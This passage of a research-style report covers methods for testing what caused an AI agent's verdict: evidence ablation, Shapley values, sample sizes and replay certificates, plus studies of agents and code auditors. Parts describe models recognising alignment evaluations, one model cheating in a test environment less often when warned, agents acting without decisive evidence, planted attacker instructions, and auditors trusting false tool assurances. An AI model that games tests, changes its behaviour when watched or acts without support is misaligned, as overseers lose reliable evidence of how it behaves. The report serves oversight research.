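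The control is necessary because the original report came from a single run, and another run on the same record might have given a different verdict. If an agent answers "benign" in 60% of runs on the unedited record, a "malicious" verdict after an edit is almost no evidence that the edit caused it. Mixing the control runs with the edited ones also reduces the risk of mistaking a change the provider makes to the model partway through for an effect of the edit.

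A neutral replacement is harder to write than it sounds. A neutral reply from the travel system might contain d.hale's office address, telephone extension and line manager. "No trips found" is not neutral, because a login from Lisbon is suspicious if the person has no trip there. Using that reply is a substitution, since it compares a trip with the absence of one.

Equal length matters because a model can behave differently just from having less to read. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) call for a placebo of this kind, with inert content and the same number of turns and tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Their proposed experiment changes only the agent's own past messages and keeps the tool results fixed, whereas testing the effect of evidence requires editing the tool results.

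The fact may also survive elsewhere in the record. If the agent wrote "the trip to Lisbon explains the login" before it searched the mailbox, replacing the travel record leaves that sentence in place, and an agent that reads it still knows about the trip. The experimenter can edit the sentence too, or restart the agent from a point before it wrote the sentence, but the restarted agent may run different searches.

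### A verdict from a fixed record, or a fresh search

In the procedure above, the agent must give a verdict without making more queries, so the experiment measures the *direct* effect of what the agent reads. If the agent may search again after the edit, the experiment measures a *total* effect, which includes the effect of whatever else it finds.

Take agent A again, for which the direct effect of the travel record was 0.04 − 0.46 = −0.42. Now let it search. Suppose that in 80% of runs it opens the employee's calendar, finds the same trip there and behaves as it did with the travel record. In the other 20% it finds nothing new. Then

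P(malicious | travel record gone, new searches allowed) = 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.124

and the total effect is 0.04 − 0.124 = −0.084, a fifth of the direct one.

Both figures are correct. A reader needs the direct effect to check whether the report gives the real reason for its verdict, because the report cites the travel record and not the calendar. A manager needs the total effect to know what would happen if the travel system went down for a day.

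If the agent can search again during the re-run, the experimenter has to change the travel system as well as the message history. Otherwise the agent can retrieve the original record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a related difficulty with agents that act on the world. If the agent has already locked d.hale's account, removing the reason from its history leaves the account locked with no explanation, a situation that may never arise in practice. To estimate the total effect, they recommend restarting before the event or changing the history and the environment together.

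CAR's resampling measures a step's total effect, which Shah lists as a limitation. Isolating the step's direct effect would require the same chance events in every branch, which is difficult once two conversations have diverged.

### Redundant records and Shapley values

Removing items one at a time can miss evidence that matters. Suppose an intruder has created a forwarding rule, and two records show it: the mailbox's activity log and the mail server's list of active rules. P(malicious) is 0.9 with either record or both, and 0.1 with neither, so removing only one record doesn't change it.

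Removing either the activity log or the server's list alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each has zero effect. Someone who tested the records separately would conclude that the agent used neither, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.8.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, avoids this. It adds the records in every possible order, notes how much each one changes the result on arrival, and takes the average. When the activity log comes first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a change of 0.8. When it comes second, it changes nothing. Its Shapley value is

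(0.8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.4

By symmetry the server's list also has 0.4, and the two values add up to the total effect of 0.8.

A Shapley value does not reveal *how* the records work together, however. Three quite different agents give the same 0.4:

| How the agent uses the records | Neither | One | Both | Fall when one is removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
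| Each adds something | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| It needs both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The difference matters to an overseer because an error in one record would reverse the verdict in the bottom row but not in the top row. Repeated evidence also lowers the value of each record. If ten records showed the same forwarding rule and any one was enough, each would have a Shapley value of only 0.08. It's therefore worth publishing the probabilities for the separate combinations alongside the values.

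The number of combinations doubles with each added result. The three results in the Lisbon case require eight conditions, two more than the earlier table has, and ten results would require 1,024. CAR therefore samples random orders of the results and pairs each order with its reverse. It also measures a combination again each time it comes up, because reusing a stored figure would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

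Shah applies the method to an agent's steps, keeping some unchanged and resampling the others. His second synthetic model failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The sampled values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third. They summed to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. When the steps were resampled one at a time, their effects added up to more than that total.

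### How many runs a comparison needs

Small experiments can easily miss a real effect. Suppose an agent returns "malicious" in 90% of runs with a record and 70% without it. In about 19% of experiments with ten runs of each kind, the runs without the record would produce at least as many malicious verdicts as the runs with it.

A standard formula gives the number of runs per arm, where an arm is one version of the record:

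n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 0.9 to 0.7,

n = (1.109 + 0.460)² ÷ 0.04 ≈ 61.5

which means 62 runs per arm. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 needs only 20, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 needs 199. Testing each of the three Lisbon results against one control would take four arms, or 248 runs at 62 each. All eight combinations would take 496.

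These runs show only how one agent responds to one alert. A claim about the agent in general needs runs on many alerts, not 62 more on the Lisbon login. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed experiment would therefore use 288 starting points from 144 tasks, with three runs per arm at each. They calculate that this could detect differences of 8 to 10 percentage points. Showing that two arms agree to within 5 points would take the equivalent of about 1,500 independent pairs.

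A difference too small to detect in 62 runs may still exist, so failing to find one doesn't show that the agent ignored its evidence. To show that, the experimenter has to state in advance the largest effect that would count as none, and then collect enough runs to rule out anything larger.

### Replay certificates and a proposed reporting standard

All of this assumes that the restored agent is in the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who work at Salesforce, argue that researchers should measure this and publish the result. Their paper, from November 2026, proposes a standard for any claim that an agent acted as it did because of something in its history. It has two requirements:

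- *An executed intervention.* The researcher restores the agent at the relevant point, changes only the part of the history that the explanation names, and lets it continue. A cheaper method is acceptable if someone has validated it against a representative set of such experiments.
- *A replay certificate.* This is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run, with no edit to the history.

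Besides the placebo, they list three ways to change a history: repairing an error in place, inserting an error, and attributing the same text to a different source. The last can have a large effect. In an experiment they cite, models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared as their own thought. An experimenter who replaces a travel record should therefore keep the replacement labelled as a reply from the travel system.

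To show why finished runs are not enough, they examined a published collection of 24,000 agent runs, some of which contained instructions planted by attackers. Among the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% had delivered the instructions through a response from an online service. But the benchmark's designers had put the instructions there in 84.6% of the classified tasks, so the high share does not show that service responses are an especially dangerous channel. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio between this channel and local files was 1.15 (interval 0.63 to 2.02), where 1 means no difference.

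They also tested the certificate by saving the state of simulated tool-using tasks at 24 points and comparing each restored run with the live one. The tools failed at random in 5% or 20% of calls. Each restored snapshot matched the saved one byte for byte, and each new process started from the same random seed as the live run. The restored runs still diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 of the 24 at the 20% rate.

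The cause was the random number generator that decided which calls failed. By the time of the snapshot, the live run had used part of the generator's sequence, but the snapshot did not record its position in that sequence. Each restored run therefore began at the wrong place and had different failures. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 states matched the live run at both rates.

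A common check, restoring each snapshot several times and comparing the copies, would have missed the problem. The five copies of each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position. Only a comparison with a separate reference run exposed the problem.

A fixed script chose every action in this experiment, so no language model was involved. The script retried each failed call until it worked, and the final grade never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such divergence changes a model's behaviour. An investigating agent might not retry, and the tests of commercial data services showed that agents can easily mistake a failed query for one that returned no results.

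How much of the original setup must be restored depends on the experiment. Re-running the agent's verdict on a fixed record requires little more than the saved text and the same model. Letting the agent search again also requires the same logs, tools and clock time, because a query for "the past hour" will return different results the next day.

Exact repetition may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to one hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four comparable pairs of replies matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 pairs matched. When exact repetition is unavailable, the standard is that repeated restored runs should produce each outcome as often as the reference runs do, within a margin set beforehand.

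Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier method that reports a measured certificate. Shah proposes publishing how often a replayed action matches the original but gives no figure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet run the full experiment they propose, so their standard is untested on the kind of claim it is meant for.

### Repairing a step, as CausalFlow does

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, also change a step and re-run what follows, but they do so to find corrections that make a failed run succeed. They ask a language model for up to three corrected versions of each step, then score the step 1 if at least one version makes the run succeed and 0 otherwise. Across four sets of problems in arithmetic, programming and web research, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

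This is useful for fixing agents, but the score is weak evidence of a cause. Suppose the agent would succeed in 30% of runs if it tried again from that step. With three useless corrections, the chance of at least one success would be about 66% (1 − 0.7³), so the step would probably count as responsible. CAR avoids this problem by estimating a proportion from repeated runs, and the ablation procedure does so with an unedited control.

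On the web research problems, Bonagiri and colleagues used a language model to predict whether the correction would have worked, instead of re-running the later steps. When they checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two sets, the prediction was right for 90.9% on one and 86.2% on the other.

The method also needs a criterion for success, and its prompts included the correct answer for reference. Leaving that answer out lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on one set of web problems and 6 on the other. Nobody has the correct answer for a new security alert, but ablation doesn't require it because it only tests whether the verdict changes.

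### Whether the agent notices the edit

Like the classifier wrapper described earlier, an agent may react to the edit itself rather than to the missing evidence. If a request for travel bookings returns office addresses, the agent might reasonably suspect tampering and escalate.

It might also recognise an experiment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that allow people to oversee AI agents are weakening. In one of the institute's tests before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. (The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.)

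Suspecting a test does not necessarily change what a model does. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes how often a model suspects a test from how much the suspicion changes its behaviour, and argues that Anthropic has published much more about how often it happens. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that telling agents they were being evaluated did not significantly change their success rate. Telling them the purpose of the test did change it substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

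*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a general warning, a single added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The warning cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment designed to tempt the model into cheating.

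Suspicion of a test can distort an ablation's result if it differs between the arms. Suppose that this suspicion makes agent A more cautious and adds 0.20 to P(malicious). If it does so in both arms, P(malicious) rises from 0.04 to 0.24 with the full trail and from 0.46 to 0.66 without the travel record, so the effect is still −0.42. If only the edited record arouses suspicion, the two figures are 0.04 and 0.66, and the effect appears to be −0.62.

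The extra replacement in step 5 is meant to detect this. If swapping an irrelevant item for neutral text also makes the agent escalate more often, part of the measured effect comes from the editing. The check is imperfect, because a strange reply about travel may stand out more in a case about a foreign login than a strange reply about something else. More natural replacements help, so the experimenter could take a real reply from another employee's case and change only the name and dates, after checking that it reveals nothing about where d.hale was that night.

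The experimenter can also count how often the agent's written reasoning mentions a test in each arm. A large difference would be a warning, but equal counts would not prove equal suspicion, since a model can recognise a test without writing it down. To look for unwritten suspicion, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits. According to cheema, in 43% of the transcripts the company linked the model's treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice, but it said little about the direction or size of the change in those choices.

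## Agents that act when the decisive record is withheld or contradicted

The ablation procedure tests one record in one case. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable experiment on 43 cases with three agents. The researchers withheld the record that decided whether an action was justified, and the agents still acted about half the time.

The cases come from the paper's benchmark, SafeActBench, which tests actions such as issuing refunds, sending documents and switching off devices, rather than benign-or-malicious verdicts.

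### A ledger that ties each fact to its subject

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of charge C2. The agent must first establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund, and how much it was. If it looks up charge C1 by mistake and reads $49.99, it has not established the amount of C2, even if C2 was also $49.99. The refund may go through correctly, but the agent had no evidence for the amount.

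SafeActBench therefore keeps an Evidence Ledger, which stores each fact together with the query that returned it and the charge, person or device it describes. For every action *a*, the researchers list the set of facts R(*a*) that the agent needs, and hide the list from the agent. Then

*a* is supported ⇔ the agent establishes every fact in R(*a*) before *a*

Ordinary software checks this condition, with no language model as judge. When human reviewers audited 300 of its judgements, they disagreed with five.

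The benchmark has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 cases the agent only judges a proposed action, in 175 it should investigate and then do nothing, and in the other 395 it should carry out one or more actions. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses (a harness is the software that runs the model and its tools). The ten combinations handled 37.7% to 67.2% of cases correctly.

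Agents went wrong mostly by acting before they had established everything they needed. In cases that called for a single action, this happened in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs that attempted one. When agents established everything first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded in at least 93% of runs.

The ledger's rule also applies to security alerts. For example, a different employee's approved trip to Lisbon would not support closing the alert about d.hale. One can also run the same experiment by withholding the record that would justify closing an alert and checking whether the agent closes it anyway. The rates from refund tasks are less likely to carry over, because in those tasks someone has asked for the action, which may push the agent towards taking it, whereas an alert contains no request to close it.

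### Withholding or changing one record

Lin and colleagues ran the experiment on 43 single-action cases with three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its model family's harness. They did not run it on the Claude and GPT models in the benchmark. In the *withheld* condition, they made one decisive record unavailable and left the task and tools unchanged. For 22 of the cases, they also built a *contradicted* version, in which they changed a field so that the action would break one of its requirements.

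Withholding the record lowered the probability of acting by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, but the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of completed runs. Comparing each case with and without its record gives these counts:

| Model | Acted only with the record | Acted with and without it | Other cases | Fall in the share that acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 1 | 45.2 points |
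| GLM-5.2 | 17 | 19 | 7 | 37.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 19 | 23 | 1 | 44.2 points |

(The "other cases" follow by arithmetic from the published figures. They include one in which GLM-5.2 acted only when the record was missing. DeepSeek has 42 cases because one of its runs with the record did not finish.)

Contradicting the decisive record lowered the probability of acting by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points. These figures cover only 22 of the cases, so they are not good evidence that contradiction is more effective than withholding. Lin and colleagues compared the two conditions on identical cases in their second harness. DeepSeek acted in 5 of 20 cases under each condition, and GLM acted in 5 of 22 under one and 6 of 22 under the other.

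In 65 of the 66 runs in which an agent acted without the record, it had called the tool that normally supplied that record, so neglecting to search does not explain those actions. DeepSeek's average calls to that tool rose from 1.12 to 2.57 when the record was missing. These counts do not show that the agents asked for the exact record or noticed that it was missing before they acted. But someone checking the trail for a call to the right tool would have found one in almost every case.

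Missing data had little influence on these results because 451 of the 453 planned runs finished. But a run that ended in an unreadable answer counted as not acting, so a fall in actions may overstate the number of correct refusals.

### Changing how the gap appears

Lin and colleagues then kept the record missing and varied what else the agent was told. The table shows how many of the 43 cases ended in an action:

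| What changed, with the record still missing | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| The agent received the relevant tool responses directly | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| The requester said the record had been checked and was satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| The task sounded urgent | 18 | 18 | 23 (of 42) |
| A warning said that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |

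Supplying the tool responses removed the agent's need to search and showed it directly what was missing. This reduced actions for all three models, but the confidence interval excluded zero only for Qwen.

The requester's assurance had a larger and perhaps surprising effect. Agents acted much less often when told that everything was in order, and all three intervals excluded zero. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with the tools than to missing evidence alone. But the assurance also mentions the missing record, which might be enough to make an agent notice the gap. The experiment did not separate the two explanations.

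The explicit warning had no clear effect, although 43 cases are too few to rule out a modest one. This result is a reason to doubt that the similar warning in AIDA's instructions explains its low rate of missed attacks.

In another test, the researchers added irrelevant records to the tool responses. The agents made 1.0 to 1.2 more information calls per run but did not clearly act less often.

### What an average leaves open about a single report

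DeepSeek's fall of 45 points could have two explanations. In some cases the agent may act only if it finds the record, while in others it acts regardless. Or it may have a roughly even chance of acting in every case when the record is missing. Lin and colleagues ran each withheld case only once, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Running each case ten times without the record could show whether the agent always acts in some cases and never in others, or has an even chance of acting in every case. If the cases fall into two groups, each would produce ten actions or none. If every case is an even chance, most would produce about five actions, and the probability of a case producing ten or none would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

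The published results give limited evidence that the groups are real. DeepSeek also ran the withheld cases in the second harness, and its decision whether to act differed between the two harnesses in 6 of the 43 cases. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of acting, the decisions would have differed in about 21. The outcome therefore seems to have depended heavily on the case, and the average describes few cases well.

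Medicine has the same problem. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die whether they receive a drug or a placebo. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. The average effect is zero either way. They give limits on the share of people who benefit, which translate directly to agents. Let P₁ be the share of cases in which the agent acts with the record, P₀ the share in which it acts without it, and *d* the share in which it acts only because the record is there. Then

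max(0, P₁ − P₀) ≤ *d* ≤ min(P₁, 1 − P₀)

GLM acted in 36 of 43 cases with the record and 20 of 43 without it, so *d* lies between 0.37 and 0.53.

An overseer reading a report already knows that the agent had the record and acted. The remaining question is whether it would have refrained without the record. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls the chance of this the *probability of necessity*, and shows that frequencies alone can limit it but not determine it. For GLM, dividing the limits on *d* by P₁ gives

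16/36 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ 23/36

or between 44% and 64%, before any allowance for the small sample. That is all the averages reveal about a GLM action picked at random from these cases.

Unlike a doctor testing a drug on a patient, an experimenter can restore an agent to its earlier state and run the same case with and without a piece of evidence. To certify that the travel record produced the verdict on d.hale, someone has to re-run that case under both conditions, with enough repetitions of each. A benchmark average may help a company choose between agents, but it cannot show what caused the verdict in this report.

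Reliance is also uneven within a single run. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had a small model answer 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia, then deleted each document it had read and re-ran the search from that point. Deleting the median document changed nothing. Yet about 36% of the documents helped the run even though they did not improve the answer of a model given only the question and that document. For example, when the agent had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, one passage gave the governor's name but not his party, and the agent used the name in its next search. In a security case, an address in a sign-in log could similarly lead to the record that settles the verdict, even if the address itself is not evidence of guilt.

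*DataTrace* (2026) tested agents that looked for the root cause of faults in data systems. When an agent first reached a relevant piece of evidence, the researchers replaced that evidence with a notice that access was restricted. Only a modest share of the well-grounded diagnoses changed. The rest may have stayed the same because other evidence led to the same answer. The researchers also did not repeat the runs with the evidence left in place, so they could not tell how much of the change was ordinary variation between runs.

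### Contradicting evidence in 95 failed runs

Agents may also have the decisive evidence and not use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly from the Who&When benchmark. For each run, they found the earliest error that led to the failure and checked whether anything in the record contradicted it before the run failed.

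Contradicting evidence was present in 68 of the runs (72%), but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. By elimination, no agent saw it in the remaining run. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

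Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error in any of the 95 runs. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next step but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

The sample contains only failures, so these figures do not measure how often agents ignore contradicting evidence in general. It leaves out every run in which an agent noticed a contradiction, corrected itself and succeeded. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and the study reports no measure of its agreement with human annotators. The researchers did not re-run any agent, so they can't rule out that the evidence influenced the 41 runs that don't mention it.

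In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) avoided selecting on failure by planting complete task solutions where agents would come across them. On a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs and opened or used it in 37–50%. In over 90% of runs on tasks with simulated phone and email apps, agents saw a description of a command that returned the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of runs. An agent might reasonably regard using a ready-made solution as cheating, so these figures probably overstate how often agents overlook ordinary evidence.

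### Computing a value, seeing it and answering with it

When an agent gives a wrong answer despite having run the right query, the result may never have reached the model, or the model may have received it and answered otherwise. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, separated these possibilities with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. The same input always gives the same output, so they could re-run all 11,007 simulations that their agents had started and check three things for each numerical question:

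- *Build*: did one of the agent's simulations print the correct value?
- *Exposure*: if so, did that value appear in something the agent received?
- *Closure*: if so, did the agent answer with it?

They compared two ways of delivering the simulator's report. In one, the software pasted the report into the conversation. In the other, it saved the report to a file and gave the agent an index, so the agent had to open the parts it wanted. Many harnesses now save long results this way. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the rates were:

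| Stage | Report pasted in | Report saved to a file |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Exposure | 96.6% | 90.7% |
| Closure | 95.3% | 82.4% |

Multiplying down each column gives the share of runs in which the agent computed the right value, saw it and answered with it. That share falls from about 60% to 47%, mainly because of closure.

The cause was that three GPT models unexpectedly left the saved report unopened in 42–60% of runs, usually reading a second output file they had set up themselves instead. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751, the correct option, while the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the last digits and chose 2.750. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about a tenth of runs.

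To confirm that the delivery method was responsible, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 at its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions. They then continued from that point three times with the saved file and three times with the other delivery method. Accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower with the saved file (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5).

The same gap could occur in a security investigation. A mailbox search might find a forwarding rule and save the results to a file, but the agent might read only the first lines and miss the rule. The log would show that the query ran and that its output included the rule, even though the model never received it. To show that the model was given the rule, the log must also record which text entered the model's context.

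Knowing the stage where an answer goes wrong also helps in choosing a fix. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to round correctly, which seemed to address the visible mistake, closure stayed at about 82%. Closure rose to 98.8% when they told it which file was authoritative, and it opened the report every time.

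## Code auditors given true and false tool reports

In the chemistry tests, the right value existed and the agent failed to read it. An agent may also read a result in full and reach the wrong verdict because the result is false. An experimenter can test for this by replacing a true result with a false one.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gave true and false tool reports to language models that look for security flaws in source code. Such models often work alongside a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. GitHub, for example, has experimented with using language models to sort static-analysis alerts, many of which are false positives. In the experiment, a model received one C or C++ function, together with notes from an analyser, and returned "vulnerable" or "safe". The model ran no searches of its own, so it did less than a full investigating agent, but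 it could check every note against the code.

The functions came from PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs functions containing real flaws with their repaired versions. A good auditor should flag the flawed version and clear the repaired one. The study covers 916 pairs and 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations, all from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI or Moonshot AI. The main results come from a study set of 187 pairs, and Liu and Gao kept the rest for developing and testing remedies.

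### One function with six sets of notes

One pair comes from gpac, an open-source video package. The function reads a number called `pps_id` and uses it to find a place in memory. The original version rejected values above 255 but accepted negative ones, which could lead outside the intended memory. The repaired version rejects negative values too.

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser so that they would know which notes were true. For each risky operation, it lists the conditions that hold whenever the program gets there, and anything the function fails to guarantee. A note that a check exists is an *assurance*, and a note that a check is missing is an *alarm*. The gpac function would receive these notes under the six conditions:

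| Condition | Notes on the gpac function | Functions in the study set |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | None | 374 |
| All true notes | Everything the analyser found | 374 |
| True, relevant | Before the repair: nothing rules out a negative `pps_id`. After it: `pps_id` is between 0 and 255 | 189 |
| True, irrelevant | Alarms about operations away from the repair, if there are any | 183 |
| False assurance (vulnerable version only) | "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)" | 83 |
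| False alarm (repaired version only) | Nothing rules out a negative `pps_id` | 97 |

Only the false assurance is in Liu and Gao's own words. Line 12 of the vulnerable version contains `return -1;` and no check, so a model that looked at the line could refute the note. In the false-alarm condition, Liu and Gao also deleted the true note about the new check but left the check itself in the code.

### Why the control is a true note about the same operation

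Given true, relevant notes on 83 vulnerable functions, the model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws. Given false assurances about the same functions, it found 64%, so the false notes lowered detection by 11 points compared with the true ones. With no notes, the model found 45%, but that figure covers all 187 vulnerable functions, including those for which Liu and Gao could not construct a false assurance. The 19-point difference between 45% and 64% therefore does not show that false assurances improve detection.

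The control needs notes as well as the same functions, because any note about an operation encourages the model to look there. If the control had no notes, the benefit of looking in the right place could hide some of the harm from the false claim. A true note about the same operation directs the model to the same place, so it works like the placebo in the ablation procedure.

### Assurances lowered detection and alarms did not

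True notes hardly improved accuracy. Showing all of them raised it by 0.02 (95% interval −0.03 to +0.07) for deepseek-chat, and by the same amount for a DeepSeek model that reasons before answering. Showing only the notes on relevant operations gave a slightly larger gain that could be due to chance.

The effect of false notes depended on their direction. The table gives results for the first four configurations:

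| Model | Flaws found: true notes → false assurance | Repaired functions cleared: true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The results for deepseek-v4-pro rest on fewer than 30 functions in each column. Liu and Gao later tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations and sometimes raised it, apparently because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

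It is less clear what caused the drop in detection. Each false assurance took the place of a true alarm, so the auditor lost a warning and gained a reassurance at the same time. The change in the share of "safe" verdicts combines both effects:

P(safe | false) − P(safe | true) = [P(safe | false) − P(safe | neutral)] + [P(safe | neutral) − P(safe | true)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding the false assurance, and the second is the effect of losing the true alarm. Liu and Gao had no neutral condition, but a later trial comes close. They deleted every assurance, leaving deepseek-chat with a list of operations in place of the false claims, and detection did not change. Losing the true alarm may therefore explain much of the drop. Or the absence of an alarm may itself reassure a model, as empty searches may have done in ALERT-BENCH.

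In a security case, three versions of a record would separate the two effects. If an intruder had logged in as d.hale, the travel system could return a true record showing no trip, a neutral reply giving an office address, or a false record showing an approved trip.

### Measuring movement towards the false claim

Accuracy can hide deference in a model that nearly always gives the same verdict. Even with true notes, kimi-k2.6 called 79% of functions vulnerable, so a false alarm had little room to push it further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

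assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on repaired functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If every audit had ended in a verdict, the rounded figures for deepseek-chat would give an assurance shift of 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 and an alarm shift of 0.21 − 0.33 = −0.12, for an asymmetry of 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23. For two of the functions it missed when given false assurances, the audit ended without a verdict, so its real assurance shift is probably a little smaller.

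An asymmetry of zero means false assurances and false alarms move verdicts equally. This would happen if notes only made a model more or less willing to call code vulnerable. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found roughly this pattern with vaguer cues. They told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". In other tests, they varied the author's reputation or the wording of the task. Across all these cues, the share of flaws detected and the share of harmless functions flagged rose and fell together, almost one for one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, changing the label from "SAFE" to "VULNERABLE" raised detection by 28 points and false positives by 32.

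Liu and Gao devised their measure after seeing the first four configurations, so they wrote down a hypothesis and analysis before running the seven new models. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them *away* from "vulnerable" by 0.06. (These figures differ by 0.17 rather than 0.16 because they are rounded.) The asymmetry was positive for all seven models except kimi-k2.6.

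The interval reflects chance in the choice of functions but not in the choice of the seven models, so it cannot be used to predict how another model would behave. Also, no outside party time-stamped the hypothesis before Liu and Gao collected the data.

These results may differ from Shahriar and colleagues' because the claims differed in how specific they were. A model can check a claim about line 12 by reading that line, but a bare label gives it nothing to look up. The two studies also used different models and controls, so this explanation is untested.

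### Models disputed alarms and repeated assurances

Liu and Gao also searched the models' answers for statements that a note was wrong. By this measure, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances, and kimi-k3 disputed 61% and 24%. However, qwen-plus disputed more of the false assurances (45%) than of the false alarms (36%).

The text search missed some disputes, so two language models labeled a sample of 80 answers. One of the researchers checked 20 of the answers and agreed with every label. After weighting, an estimated 70–81% of answers rejected the false note when it was an alarm, and 43–50% did when it was an assurance.

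When the note raised an alarm, the models typically went to the line, quoted the check they found there and called the note a false positive. They more often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on.

Assurances may be harder to refute than alarms, because the model can refute an alarm by finding one check in the code but has to establish that there is none to refute an assurance. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat to verify each claim in a separate call, with no audit to perform. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, and wrongly refuted only 2% of the true assurances. This suggests that the model could usually detect a false assurance but often did not try to verify it during an audit.

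Difficulty still had some effect. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 of the vulnerable functions and every false alarm in 48 of the repaired ones. It also wrongly refuted 45% of the true alarms, so its success against false alarms partly reflected a general tendency to dispute alarms.

### Warnings in the prompt and a separate check

The most promising instruction presented each assurance as something "to verify". On the study set, it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. Liu and Gao had chosen this wording as the best of four on those same functions, which favours a wording that happened to do well there. On 66 new functions, detection rose from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.

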